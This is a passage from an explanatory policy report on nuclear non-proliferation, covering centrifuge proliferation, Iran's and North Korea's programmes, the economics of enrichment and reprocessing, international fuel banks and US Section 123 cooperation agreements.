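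By then, the network's centrifuge and weapon designs were stored as computer files. This seriously concerned the IAEA because anyone with a copy could pass it on.

### Can most states build centrifuges unaided?

R. Scott Kemp, a former State Department adviser who co-wrote the 2008 article, argues that governments have placed too much faith in controlling technology. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. If he is right, export controls can at most delay a determined government.

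Kemp's main evidence is the history of centrifuge programmes, and he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In 14 of the 21 programmes he studied, the country built centrifuges with few people and modest technical means, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp estimates that programmes that developed simple machines for themselves took two years on average. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, agrees with him that controls on centrifuges have leaked and will continue to leak.

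Kemp explains this by noting that ordinary manufacturing has improved while the basic centrifuge has stayed the same. Tools that only the most advanced countries had in the 1950s became common in the 1970s and 1980s. In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), he estimates that a few engineers and several dozen technicians could build a plant able to make material for one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million. He also cites studies that the American and British governments once kept secret, including an early American one which concluded that even countries with little industry could enrich uranium in a small centrifuge plant.

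The programmes that most worried governments took much longer than two years. Iran took 19 years to get from its first blueprints to its first complete cascade, of 164 machines. Libya worked on centrifuges for about 20 years without enriching any uranium. Iraq needed more than three years and German help to test one machine. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not organise the research, and in MIT News' *3 Questions* he says that running a research and development programme is still the hard part.

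These delays do not settle whether Kemp is right, because his claim is about countries that do without foreign designs, and all these countries used them. Montgomery thinks the Khan network slowed its customers down by selling them a poor design and giving intelligence agencies familiar parts to look for. In his view, the spread of centrifuges turned out to be a success for non-proliferation. But if bad imported designs caused much of the delay, export controls did not cause all of it. A government without access to Khan might have chosen a simpler machine and finished sooner.

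Kemp's two-year average is also less alarming than it sounds, because it covers only the time a country took to complete a centrifuge design. A state using machines like Iran's first type would need about 6,000 of them to make one significant quantity a year from natural uranium. It would have to get them all running reliably together, and Iran lost much of its time trying to do that.

North Korea might have been the best test of his claim, but specialists disagree about what it made itself. Joshua Pollack and Kemp argued in 2013 that it had learned to produce the main centrifuge equipment at home. According to The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013), David Albright and Olli Heinonen replied that machine tools that Pollack and Kemp took to be North Korean were European. They added that nobody knew how much North Korea had stockpiled before export controls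 became stricter.

Kemp would keep the controls. He thinks they still make it harder for countries to acquire more powerful centrifuges, and harder for governments that run research badly to succeed. But he thinks controls are not enough on their own. Most states that learned to build centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build a bomb. He attributes this mainly to their security, their ties with the United States and the stigma attached to nuclear weapons. He therefore wants governments to do more to address the threats and ambitions that make a state want a bomb. On this view, the delay that controls cause still has some value, provided that governments use the time for diplomacy.

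### Iran's reactor and its enrichment plants

Iran bought a power reactor and built enrichment plants in separate programmes. West German companies began building the Bushehr power station under the Shah and left after the 1979 revolution. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it, and the reactor began supplying electricity in 2011. Russia supplies the fuel and is supposed to take it back after use. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said Bushehr was not of international concern.

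Iran's enrichment programme was secret for more than 15 years. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a site at Natanz, south of Tehran, and in February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants there. Iran's safeguards terms at the time did not require it to declare a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material, so the construction was arguably legal. But Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by testing centrifuges with uranium in 1999 and 2002 without telling the agency, and by not reporting some of its uranium imports.

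In September 2009 Iran disclosed another plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The United States, Britain and France announced days later that they had known about it for some time. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Filled with Iran's first type of centrifuge, it would have done about 2,700 SWU a year, or 2 percent of what a reactor of Bushehr's size needs. But starting from Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, it could have made enough material for about two bombs a year. This is the strongest evidence from the plants themselves that Iran wanted more than fuel.

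Iran replied that it needed a protected site because Israel and the United States had threatened to bomb Natanz. It also argued that it could not rely on foreign fuel, since its investment in the French-led Eurodif plant had never brought it any enriched uranium. But its own plants were too small to fuel the Bushehr reactor. Even running together, the roughly 19,000 centrifuges Iran had installed by 2013 could have met only about a seventh of the reactor's needs, though they could have enriched enough uranium for three bombs a year.

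The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapon design before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. It found no credible sign of such work after that, and no evidence that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. The separation of nuclear power from enrichment and reprocessing held at Bushehr in the narrow sense that no diversion was found, but it had little effect on Iran's centrifuge programme, which did not depend on the reactor.

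### The 2015 deal

Britain, France and Germany had tried to end Iran's programme while it was still small. Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 and signed the Additional Protocol that December. In March 2005 it offered to limit the expansion of enrichment and to give up reprocessing. The Europeans wanted enrichment to stop permanently, and in August they offered incentives that included reactor technology and assured fuel. Iran refused and started enriching again in January 2006.

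Sanctions and sabotage followed, including Stuxnet, a computer virus that destroyed centrifuges at Natanz. By 2013 they had damaged Iran's economy and slowed its enrichment, but the programme was far larger than the one Iran had offered to limit in 2005. The United States, which had backed the European demand, now accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. Iran reached the 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China.

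| Subject | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% until early 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 202 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow | About 2,700 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges, without uranium | 15 years |
| Reprocessing | No plant | No plant | 15 years |
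| Arak heavy-water reactor | Under construction | Core disabled; new design to make less plutonium | Limits on spent fuel for the reactor's lifetime |

Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia, applied the Additional Protocol and received relief from sanctions. Inspectors were to monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. This monitoring was the deal's main protection against secret plants, because Iran would have needed a second, hidden source of both centrifuges and uranium to supply one.

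Critics objected that the most important limits would expire while Iran kept its plants and its trained engineers. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that Iran could reach a bomb by obeying the deal and waiting. Supporters answered that a delay of ten to fifteen years was worth having, and that the treaty ban on nuclear weapons would still apply afterwards.

The limits did not last until their expiry dates. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was complying with them until 2019, a year after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored sanctions. Because the United States withdrew, nobody can say whether Iran would have kept to the limits for the full term.

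### From the American withdrawal to the war of 2026

Iran went beyond the limits in steps, which let it press for sanctions relief at each stage. It exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow in November and began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. That April it began enriching to 60 percent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

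Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent then grew from 182 kilograms in late 2024 to 409 in May 2025 and about 441 by 13 June. By then Iran had about 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium at all levels, nearly 50 times the deal's limit. No other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and Iran had no reactor that used it as fuel.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next morning, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites.

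A longer war began on 28 February 2026. Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el regreso de inspectores* (2026) reports that the war brought new strikes on the same nuclear sites, but Reuters mentions only the June 2025 strikes when it describes the damage. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*), where Russia and China have vetoes.

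Going into December 2026, nobody outside Iran could say reliably how much enriched uranium it had or where it kept it. The IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent still dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency also can't count Iran's centrifuges or confirm that enrichment has stopped. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in November 2025 that enrichment had stopped because the plants had been bombed.

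Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has proposed restoring inspections in small steps. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as reported by Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran has meanwhile raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, according to Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*

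The attacks almost certainly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, perhaps to zero, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown how much capacity remained. If the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived, a small secret plant could enrich it to weapons grade.

### The dispute over "zero enrichment"

The United States and Iran held five rounds of talks before the June 2025 attacks and disagreed mainly about whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. In April 2025 the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, spoke of returning to 3.67 percent enrichment, but a day later he said that Iran must eliminate enrichment. Araghchi answered that a deal banning weapons was possible, but not one banning enrichment.

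If Iran accepted the American demand for "zero enrichment", any working centrifuge there would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants of 1946 saw the same practical advantage in international ownership. Iran would have no reserve of machines to use if it left a deal, and less reason to employ centrifuge engineers. A ban would also make it harder for Saudi Arabia to claim a right to enrich uranium. Iran would lose little electricity, because its Bushehr plant runs on Russian fuel.

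However, the demand that Iran give up enrichment has failed since 2003. Iran refused when it had hardly any centrifuges, when it was under heavy sanctions, and again just before the bombing. Each refusal left its programme without agreed limits for some years, and the only period of strict limits came after the United States dropped the demand. Iran also treats enrichment as a right under Article IV and a matter of national pride, so a government that gave it up would suffer politically at home.

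A ban would need at least as much inspection as a cap. Iran's engineers would still know how to build centrifuges, so inspectors would have to search for secret plants, with the kind of access that Iran now refuses. The strikes may have made a ban easier for Iran to accept, because it has fewer plants to lose, but they may also have convinced its leaders that only a bomb would protect them. In its November 2026 report, the IAEA still presented renewed inspections as a step towards a wider agreement, which had not yet been reached.

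### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea obtained its first bomb material without centrifuges. It built a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and a reprocessing plant nearby. The reactor used natural uranium and graphite, like early British reactors whose design was public. It started up in 1986 and produced about 25 megawatts of heat, enough to make roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium a year.

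North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. The Soviet Union never delivered the reactors, and North Korea did not accept inspections until 1992. The IAEA's measurements then suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the agency demanded a special inspection of two waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

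Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant. In return, a group led by the United States promised it fuel oil and two large light-water reactors. The new reactors would have made about 80 times as much plutonium as the Yongbyon reactor, but in spent fuel that North Korea could not have reprocessed without breaking the agreement. The freeze lasted eight years, with inspectors present. The new reactors fell far behind schedule and were never finished.

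In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment as well. The fuel oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. Article X of the treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It then reprocessed about 8,000 fuel rods stored under inspection since 1994, and exploded its first bomb in 2006.

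That bomb used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that Khan's network did not significantly speed up the first test. The centrifuges mattered later. North Korea chose the better of the two Pakistani designs, and he thinks it was probably making its own parts by 2009. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Foreign governments had suspected an enrichment programme for years but had not found the plant, although it was at the country's most closely watched nuclear site.

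NPT members have never agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. This preserves a legal claim against the country, but neither the treaty nor the IAEA has any way to take back the plutonium or the plants.

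## Buying fuel instead of making it

Most countries with power reactors rely on foreign fuel, though Iran defended its centrifuges partly by arguing that it could not. At the end of October 2026, the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* listed 443 operable reactors in 31 countries. Bangladesh became the 32nd on 17 November, when its first reactor began supplying electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association. Turkey may be next, as Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, hopes to start loading fuel there in December, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026).

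Twelve of the 32 countries have a plant for enrichment or reprocessing, and 20 have neither.

| Group | Countries | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed, with sensitive technologies | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan | 289 |
| Not nuclear-armed, with sensitive technologies | Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Japan, Netherlands | 40 |
| Neither enrichment nor reprocessing | 20 others, including South Korea, Canada, Ukraine, Spain and the United Arab Emirates | 115 |

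The twelve countries include Argentina, whose enrichment plant is small, and Iran, whose known plants may no longer work. Germany still has an enrichment plant but is not included because it closed its last power reactors in 2023.

The countries that depend most on nuclear electricity mostly buy their enrichment. Of the twelve countries that got more than 30 percent of their electricity from reactors, only France enriches or reprocesses. Slovakia got 64 percent and Ukraine 52 percent without doing either. The twelve countries with their own fuel plants have about three-quarters of the world's reactors, which could suggest that a large nuclear industry needs such plants, but most of the nuclear-armed countries built their first plants for weapons.

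### What enrichment costs

Making a kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent takes about 6.2 SWU and 10.2 kilograms of natural uranium. In the reactor, the fuel gives off about 1,200 megawatt-hours of heat, which the power station turns into about 400 megawatt-hours of electricity.

American power companies paid an average of $108.70 per SWU for enrichment in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026). Much of this enrichment came under older contracts, so a new customer in 2026 would probably pay more. The table therefore also gives the cost at $200 per SWU.

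| Needed for 1 kg of fuel | Price | Cost per kg of fuel | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, 6.2 SWU | $108.70 per SWU | $680 | $1.70 |
| Enrichment, 6.2 SWU | $200 per SWU | $1,250 | $3.10 |
| Natural uranium, 26.6 pounds of oxide | $58.46 per pound | $1,550 | $3.90 |

Estimates of the full cost of electricity from a new reactor vary widely, mainly because construction costs and interest rates vary. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a round figure within the range of estimates, enrichment accounts for about 2 percent of the cost at the 2025 enrichment price and 3 percent at $200 per SWU. The share is larger for an old reactor whose owner has paid off the construction debt, but doubling the 2025 enrichment price would still add only $1.70 per megawatt-hour.

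A national enrichment plant would replace only imported enrichment. A country without good uranium mines would still have to import uranium, which cost more than twice as much as enrichment in 2025.

### Why small national plants rarely pay

An enrichment plant just large enough to supply one big reactor would do about 125,000 SWU a year. Its output would be worth about $14 million at the 2025 price, or $25 million at $200 per SWU. That income would have to cover construction, staff, security, maintenance and centrifuge development.

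Large plants spread these costs over much more output. The French company Orano is spending about €1.7 billion to add 2.5 million SWU of yearly capacity to its plant in southern France. If a country could build a small plant at the same cost per unit of capacity, it would pay roughly $100 million. Repaying that over 25 years at 8 percent interest would cost about $75 per SWU, which is affordable.

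Staff costs are harder to scale down. If the small plant needed 200 people at $100,000 a year each, their pay alone would come to $160 per SWU. A plant twenty times as large with twice the staff would spend only $16 per SWU on pay. A country that could not buy centrifuges for the small plant would also have to pay for years of development before it sold anything.

Even Japan, with 33 operable reactors, has not built enough enrichment capacity to supply them. *六ヶ所再処理工場* (Asaishi, 2026), a presentation by the head of a group suing to stop Japan's fuel-cycle complex at Rokkasho, lists the capacity of the enrichment plant there as reduced from 1.5 million SWU a year to 450,000. That is enough for fewer than four large reactors.

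These figures show that a country loses little by buying enrichment, but also that a determined government could afford to do its own. If a small plant charged twice the $200 price, electricity from the reactor it supplied would cost about $3 more per megawatt-hour. A government might reasonably pay that for independence, as it might for a domestic steel industry or a grain reserve. An uneconomic plant is therefore weak evidence that its owner wants a bomb, unless the plant is also too small to provide much independence, as Iran's were.

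### Reprocessing and the Rokkasho plant

Giving up reprocessing usually saves money. Japan's reprocessing program has been the most expensive, though delays and new safety rules have made its costs unusually high.

Construction of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, in the north of Japan's main island, began in 1993, with completion planned for 1997. Tests between 2006 and 2008 revealed problems with the equipment that turns liquid waste into glass, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024). After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the plant also had to meet stricter safety rules. The owner has postponed completion 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027, but the governor of Aomori, the surrounding prefecture, says it "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026).

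The power companies are more optimistic. In June, Kansai Electric's *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026) told Fukui Prefecture, which hosts the company's reactors, that the target had not changed and that no major issues remained in the regulator's review of the detailed design.

Building the Rokkasho plant was first estimated to cost 760 billion yen, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By 2025 the construction cost had reached 3.7 trillion yen, or about $25 billion. The whole project, including 40 years of operation and the eventual dismantling, would cost 15.6 trillion yen, or $104 billion, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025).

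The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If it ran at that rate for all 40 years, it would process 32,000 tonnes at a cost of about $3,250 per kilogram. Each kilogram of spent fuel would yield about 8 grams of plutonium, enough for roughly 110 grams of MOX fuel. The uranium and enrichment needed to make the same amount of ordinary fuel would cost about $245 at 2025 prices. The uranium recovered from the spent fuel would add about $140 if it were worth as much as natural uranium, bringing the value of the recovered material to less than $400, compared with the $3,250 spent to recover it.

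Rokkasho's delays explain only part of this gap. Doing the same work at a third of the price would still cost nearly three times as much as the recovered material was worth. This agrees with Keeny's finding in the 1990s that new fuel had stayed cheaper than recovered plutonium. The calculation leaves out the cost of making MOX, which is harder to handle than ordinary fuel.

Defenders of reprocessing can subtract the cost of burying spent fuel whole, but they must then add the cost of burying the vitrified waste it leaves, which also needs a deep repository. The Japanese government also argues that recycling reduces the volume and toxicity of the waste and gives a country with few resources more energy of its own. However, AP (2026) reports that a reactor central to Japan's plan for using the plutonium failed.

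Japan has continued with its reprocessing plant partly because stopping would create other problems. Power companies pay a reprocessing fee on each year's spent fuel whether or not the plant operates, and pass the cost on to their customers. They also need somewhere to send the fuel, because their cooling pools are nearly 80 percent full and a reactor with a full pool has to shut down. Aomori prefecture accepted the spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and could ask the companies to remove it if the plant never opened.

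Closing a reprocessing plant is slow and expensive as well. In 2018 Japan's regulator approved a plan to dismantle the older plant at Tokai, which Carter's officials had tried to change in 1977. The work will take 70 years and cost about 1 trillion yen, or $9 billion, according to The Japan Times (2018).

Japan already owned 45.8 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than 5,700 significant quantities, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). Most of it is in Britain and France, which reprocessed the fuel. At full capacity, Rokkasho would add 6.6 tonnes a year. Under the operator's January 2026 plan, the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes in the second half of fiscal 2027, but the neighbouring MOX plant would not produce fuel until fiscal 2030, according to the panel's *New provisional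 operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). The stock would grow in the meantime unless Japanese reactors used more of the plutonium held abroad.

### Multinational plants and fuel take-back

Few countries would want their own enrichment or reprocessing plants if cost were the only concern, but governments also fear that a foreign supplier will cut off their fuel. In October 2003 ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that only plants under multinational control should enrich uranium or separate plutonium. His proposal revived part of the American plan of 1946, but it would have left power reactors under national control.

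An expert group that ElBaradei appointed reported in February 2005. It described five approaches, ranging from better commercial contracts and IAEA-backed supply guarantees to joint ownership of existing and new plants. ElBaradei also asked governments to build no new enrichment or reprocessing plants for five years. The United States, France, Japan, Brazil and Iran were all planning or building plants at the time, and the pause never happened. No government converted a national plant to IAEA control.

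Urenco was already a working example of joint ownership. Each of the three governments behind it can watch the others, and none can easily use the company's plants to make weapons on its own. But joint ownership can spread knowledge if every partner's engineers can see the machines, as happened when Khan copied Urenco's blueprints.

Russia set up an international enrichment centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, in 2007. Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine bought shares, which entitled them to enrichment services but gave them no access to the technology. Russia had offered Iran a similar arrangement in 2005, with joint enrichment on Russian soil. Iran refused, and when the United States suggested a regional consortium in 2025, Iran insisted on enriching in its own territory. A shared plant abroad could have met Iran's need for fuel, but Iran would not have controlled the enrichment.

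In 2006 the Bush administration announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, in which a few countries would enrich uranium, lease fuel to the others and take it back after use. The customers would give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United States would also start reprocessing again, with new methods that did not produce pure plutonium.

Taking back the spent fuel was the most useful part of the offer. It would have removed the plutonium from the customer's territory and spared the customer the cost of burying the waste. But the United States had nowhere to bury its own spent fuel, and accepting foreign waste would have been unpopular. The United States had also spent thirty years telling other countries that they did not need to reprocess.

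Many governments disliked the division into suppliers and customers. Argentina, Canada, Australia and South Africa all showed new interest in enrichment around this time, and some analysts thought they were trying to avoid becoming permanent customers. By September 2007 the partnership's statement of principles said members would not give up any rights. The Obama administration cancelled the domestic reprocessing programme in 2009, and a discussion forum under another name replaced the partnership in 2010.

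Russia is the main country that offers to take back spent fuel from power reactors. In 2017 it agreed to do so for Bangladesh's new reactors. Such agreements do not guarantee prompt removal, however. Russia has one with Iran, but spent fuel has been accumulating at Bushehr.

### Fuel reserves

A less ambitious plan was to keep a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal supply failed. In 2006 six supplier countries proposed backup supplies for customers that chose not to pursue enrichment or reprocessing. Developing countries objected to the condition, and the reserves that followed did not require any country to give up enrichment.

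| Scheme | What it offers | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Russian reserve at Angarsk | 120 tonnes, released through the IAEA | 2010 |
| American reserve | About 230 tonnes when established, made by diluting surplus weapons uranium | 2011 |
| British fuel assurance | A promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts; no stock | 2011 |
| IAEA bank in Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes, owned by the IAEA | 2019 |

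Russia pays to store the Angarsk uranium. If a country without nuclear weapons loses its supply for reasons unrelated to technology or commerce, the head of the IAEA can ask Russia to release some, and the country pays the market price. The country must have placed all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. Because the uranium is on Russian territory, the reserve is clearly less dependable if Russia itself caused the interruption.

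The bank in Kazakhstan was meant to be less dependent on any one supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered $50 million for it in 2006 if governments contributed another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates contributed a total of $150 million, enough for an estimated 20 years of operation, according to the trade news agency NucNet. The first uranium arrived in October 2019 and the last that December.

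A country can buy from the bank only if it has lost its supply through exceptional circumstances and cannot replace it commercially or by any other arrangement. It also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement and must have no safeguards problem under consideration by the IAEA's board, according to the IAEA. The agency says the bank does not limit anyone's right to develop nuclear energy and must not distort the market.

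The stock is small. The IAEA estimates that it would typically fill the core of one large reactor. Alternatively, it would cover four yearly reloads of 20 tonnes each, with some left over. It could help one or two countries through a crisis, but all the world's reactors together would use it up in about five days.

A country that buys uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan could still have difficulty getting it into a reactor. The bank holds uranium hexafluoride, and only a few companies can turn that into fuel assemblies for a particular reactor. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. A country in a dispute with Russia would depend on China to keep the other route open.

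Nobody had asked for any of the bank's uranium as of the host plant's statement to local media, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may still be useful, because a reserve can reassure countries without being used. Andrew Bieniawski of NTI hoped it would give countries enough confidence to decide against "an expensive, indigenous enrichment capacity". But it is hard to find a country that has changed its enrichment plans because of the bank. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment, but did so in 2009, ten years before the uranium arrived.

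The safeguards rule also limits what the bank can do for non-proliferation. Iran would not have qualified in most years since 2003, because the IAEA's board was considering its breaches. Excluding such a country is sensible, but the bank therefore offers the least to the governments whose enrichment plans cause the most concern.

### When suppliers stopped supplying

The fear of a cut-off has some basis. The United States supplied almost all enrichment outside the Soviet bloc when it stopped taking orders in 1974. It turned away customers that had broken no rules, and countries planning reactors had to find another supplier or wait. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 gave customers a second reason to doubt American promises.

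These decisions encouraged other suppliers such as Urenco and Eurodif to expand, and West European power companies also bought enrichment from the Soviet Union. The events of 1974 are therefore good evidence against relying on a single supplier, but weaker evidence for building a national plant, because within a few years most customers could buy elsewhere.

Iran's experience with Eurodif is more complicated than Iranian officials usually suggest. Under the Shah, Iran lent $1 billion for the Eurodif enrichment plant and acquired an indirect 10 percent stake, which entitled it to 10 percent of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled Iran's reactor contracts and stopped paying Eurodif. It later demanded enriched uranium, and France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, when France agreed to repay the loan with interest.

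Iran therefore had a stake in an enrichment plant and received nothing from it, which is a fair warning to anyone offered shares in a multinational plant. But Iran had abandoned the original plan, and although it lost money and confidence through the dispute, it lost no electricity because it had no power reactor in operation until 2011. Ukraine is worse off, because its share in the Angarsk centre is of no practical use while Russia is at war with Ukraine.

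Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested a much larger part of the market, since Russia has the world's largest enrichment industry. According to the consultancy UxC's *Enrichment Market Outlook*, the most important influence on the enrichment market is power companies' decision to turn away from Russian supplies. In this case many customers wanted to stop buying from Russia, although they also feared that Russia might stop selling first.

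The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium from August 2024, with exceptions until the end of 2027 for companies that cannot find another source. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting its exports to the United States. American companies have moved away slowly. The EIA reports that Russian enrichment still made up 26 percent of their purchases in 2025, ahead of the United States at 23 percent, France at 18, Britain at 14 and the Netherlands at 8. The Russian share came to about 3.4 million SWU, enough for 27 large reactors.

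Congress also set aside about $2.7 billion to expand domestic production of nuclear fuel. Other governments can reasonably ask why they should trust foreign suppliers when the United States is paying to depend on them less. The United States can answer that its 94 reactors are a large enough market to support a commercial plant, and that two reactors are not. That is a good economic argument, but it doesn't address the concern about security. A small country has more reason than the United States to worry about being cut off.

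### Several sellers and a stockpile

Supporters of relying on the market reply that a customer with several possible suppliers does not need a special guarantee. Prices since 2022 give this view some support. The average American enrichment price rose 11 percent in 2025, but this added less than 20 cents to the cost of a megawatt-hour. No American or European reactor is known to have closed because its owner could not buy enriched uranium.

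Ukraine is the hardest case, because Russia, its main fuel supplier, invaded it. All 15 of its reactors are Soviet-designed, and for decades they depended on Soviet and then Russian fuel. Ukraine began testing fuel assemblies from the American company Westinghouse in the 2000s, and after the invasion it stopped buying Russian fuel altogether. Russian forces occupied the six reactors at Zaporizhzhia, but Ukraine kept its other reactors supplied.

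The years of preparation mattered because, although enriched uranium is much the same from any country, fuel assemblies have to fit the reactor and regulators need time to approve a new design. Hungary and Slovakia, which also run Russian-designed reactors, have found it harder to change supplier quickly. A country that buys its first reactor from Russia can reduce this risk by getting a second company's fuel approved before any dispute with Russia.

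Customers can also store fuel, which is much more compact than coal or gas. At the end of 2025, commercial inventories in the United States held 170 million pounds of uranium in various stages of processing, about four times what American reactors loaded that year. Three years of fuel for one large reactor weighs 60 tonnes. The uranium and enrichment in it would cost about $134 million at 2025 prices, and 5 percent interest on that would add less than $1 per megawatt-hour. Storing fuel is cheaper protection than the small national plant considered earlier, and the owner would not need to master any new technology.

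A stockpile of reactor fuel would give a country time to find another supplier, but it would also give a country with a secret enrichment plant more fuel to turn into bomb material. Suppliers could reduce this danger by delivering finished fuel assemblies or by holding part of the reserve in another country. Holding fuel abroad would be the safer option for other countries, but the customer would again depend on a foreign government to release it.

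The argument for relying on the market is weakest when the major suppliers act together. Having several sellers protects a customer if one of them has an accident, raises its prices or enters a political dispute with the customer. It gave India little protection after 1992, when all the main exporters made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Most governments would consider such a cut-off a proper consequence of staying outside the non-proliferation system. But a government that expects to quarrel with the suppliers over its nuclear programme will see it as a risk that a national plant would remove.

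Most countries can generate nuclear electricity more cheaply by buying fuel from several suppliers and storing enough for a few years than by building their own enrichment plant. But buying fuel doesn't satisfy a government that wants a plant for prestige, for exports or to be able to build a bomb sooner. Saudi Arabia, for example, wants to sell nuclear fuel abroad, although the Arms Control Association cites an international assessment that its uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

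## Cooperation agreements and the gold standard

The United States has tried to restrain ambitions like Saudi Arabia's through cooperation agreements. A country that wants American reactors, reactor fuel or major components must first sign a 123 agreement. In the strictest kind, known as the gold standard, the partner legally gives up enrichment and reprocessing. Members of Congress often use the term to include the Additional Protocol. The United States has 26 agreements under Section 123, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The United Arab Emirates accepted the gold standard in 2009 and Taiwan in 2014, but most partners have promised much less.

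### What Section 123 requires

Congress wrote most of the present conditions into the law in 1978, after India's nuclear test. There are nine:

1. Safeguards apply to everything the United States supplies for as long as the partner has it, even if the agreement ends.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities.
3. The partner uses nothing from the United States for nuclear explosives, research on them or any other military purpose.
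4. If a partner without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its exports back.
5. The partner needs American consent to pass anything on to another country.
6. The partner protects nuclear material adequately against theft.
7. The partner needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material, or to alter it in other ways.
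8. The United States approves in advance any place where the partner stores separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions apply to material and plants that the partner produces with sensitive technology from the United States.

The requirement of US consent to enrich or reprocess covers only material that the United States supplied, or that the partner produced with American material or equipment. A country could therefore mine its own uranium and enrich it in centrifuges of its own design without US consent. Under the gold standard, the same plant would breach the agreement, regardless of who built it or where the uranium came from. Nuclear Engineering International points out that the gold standard is a policy of past administrations and does not appear in Section 123.

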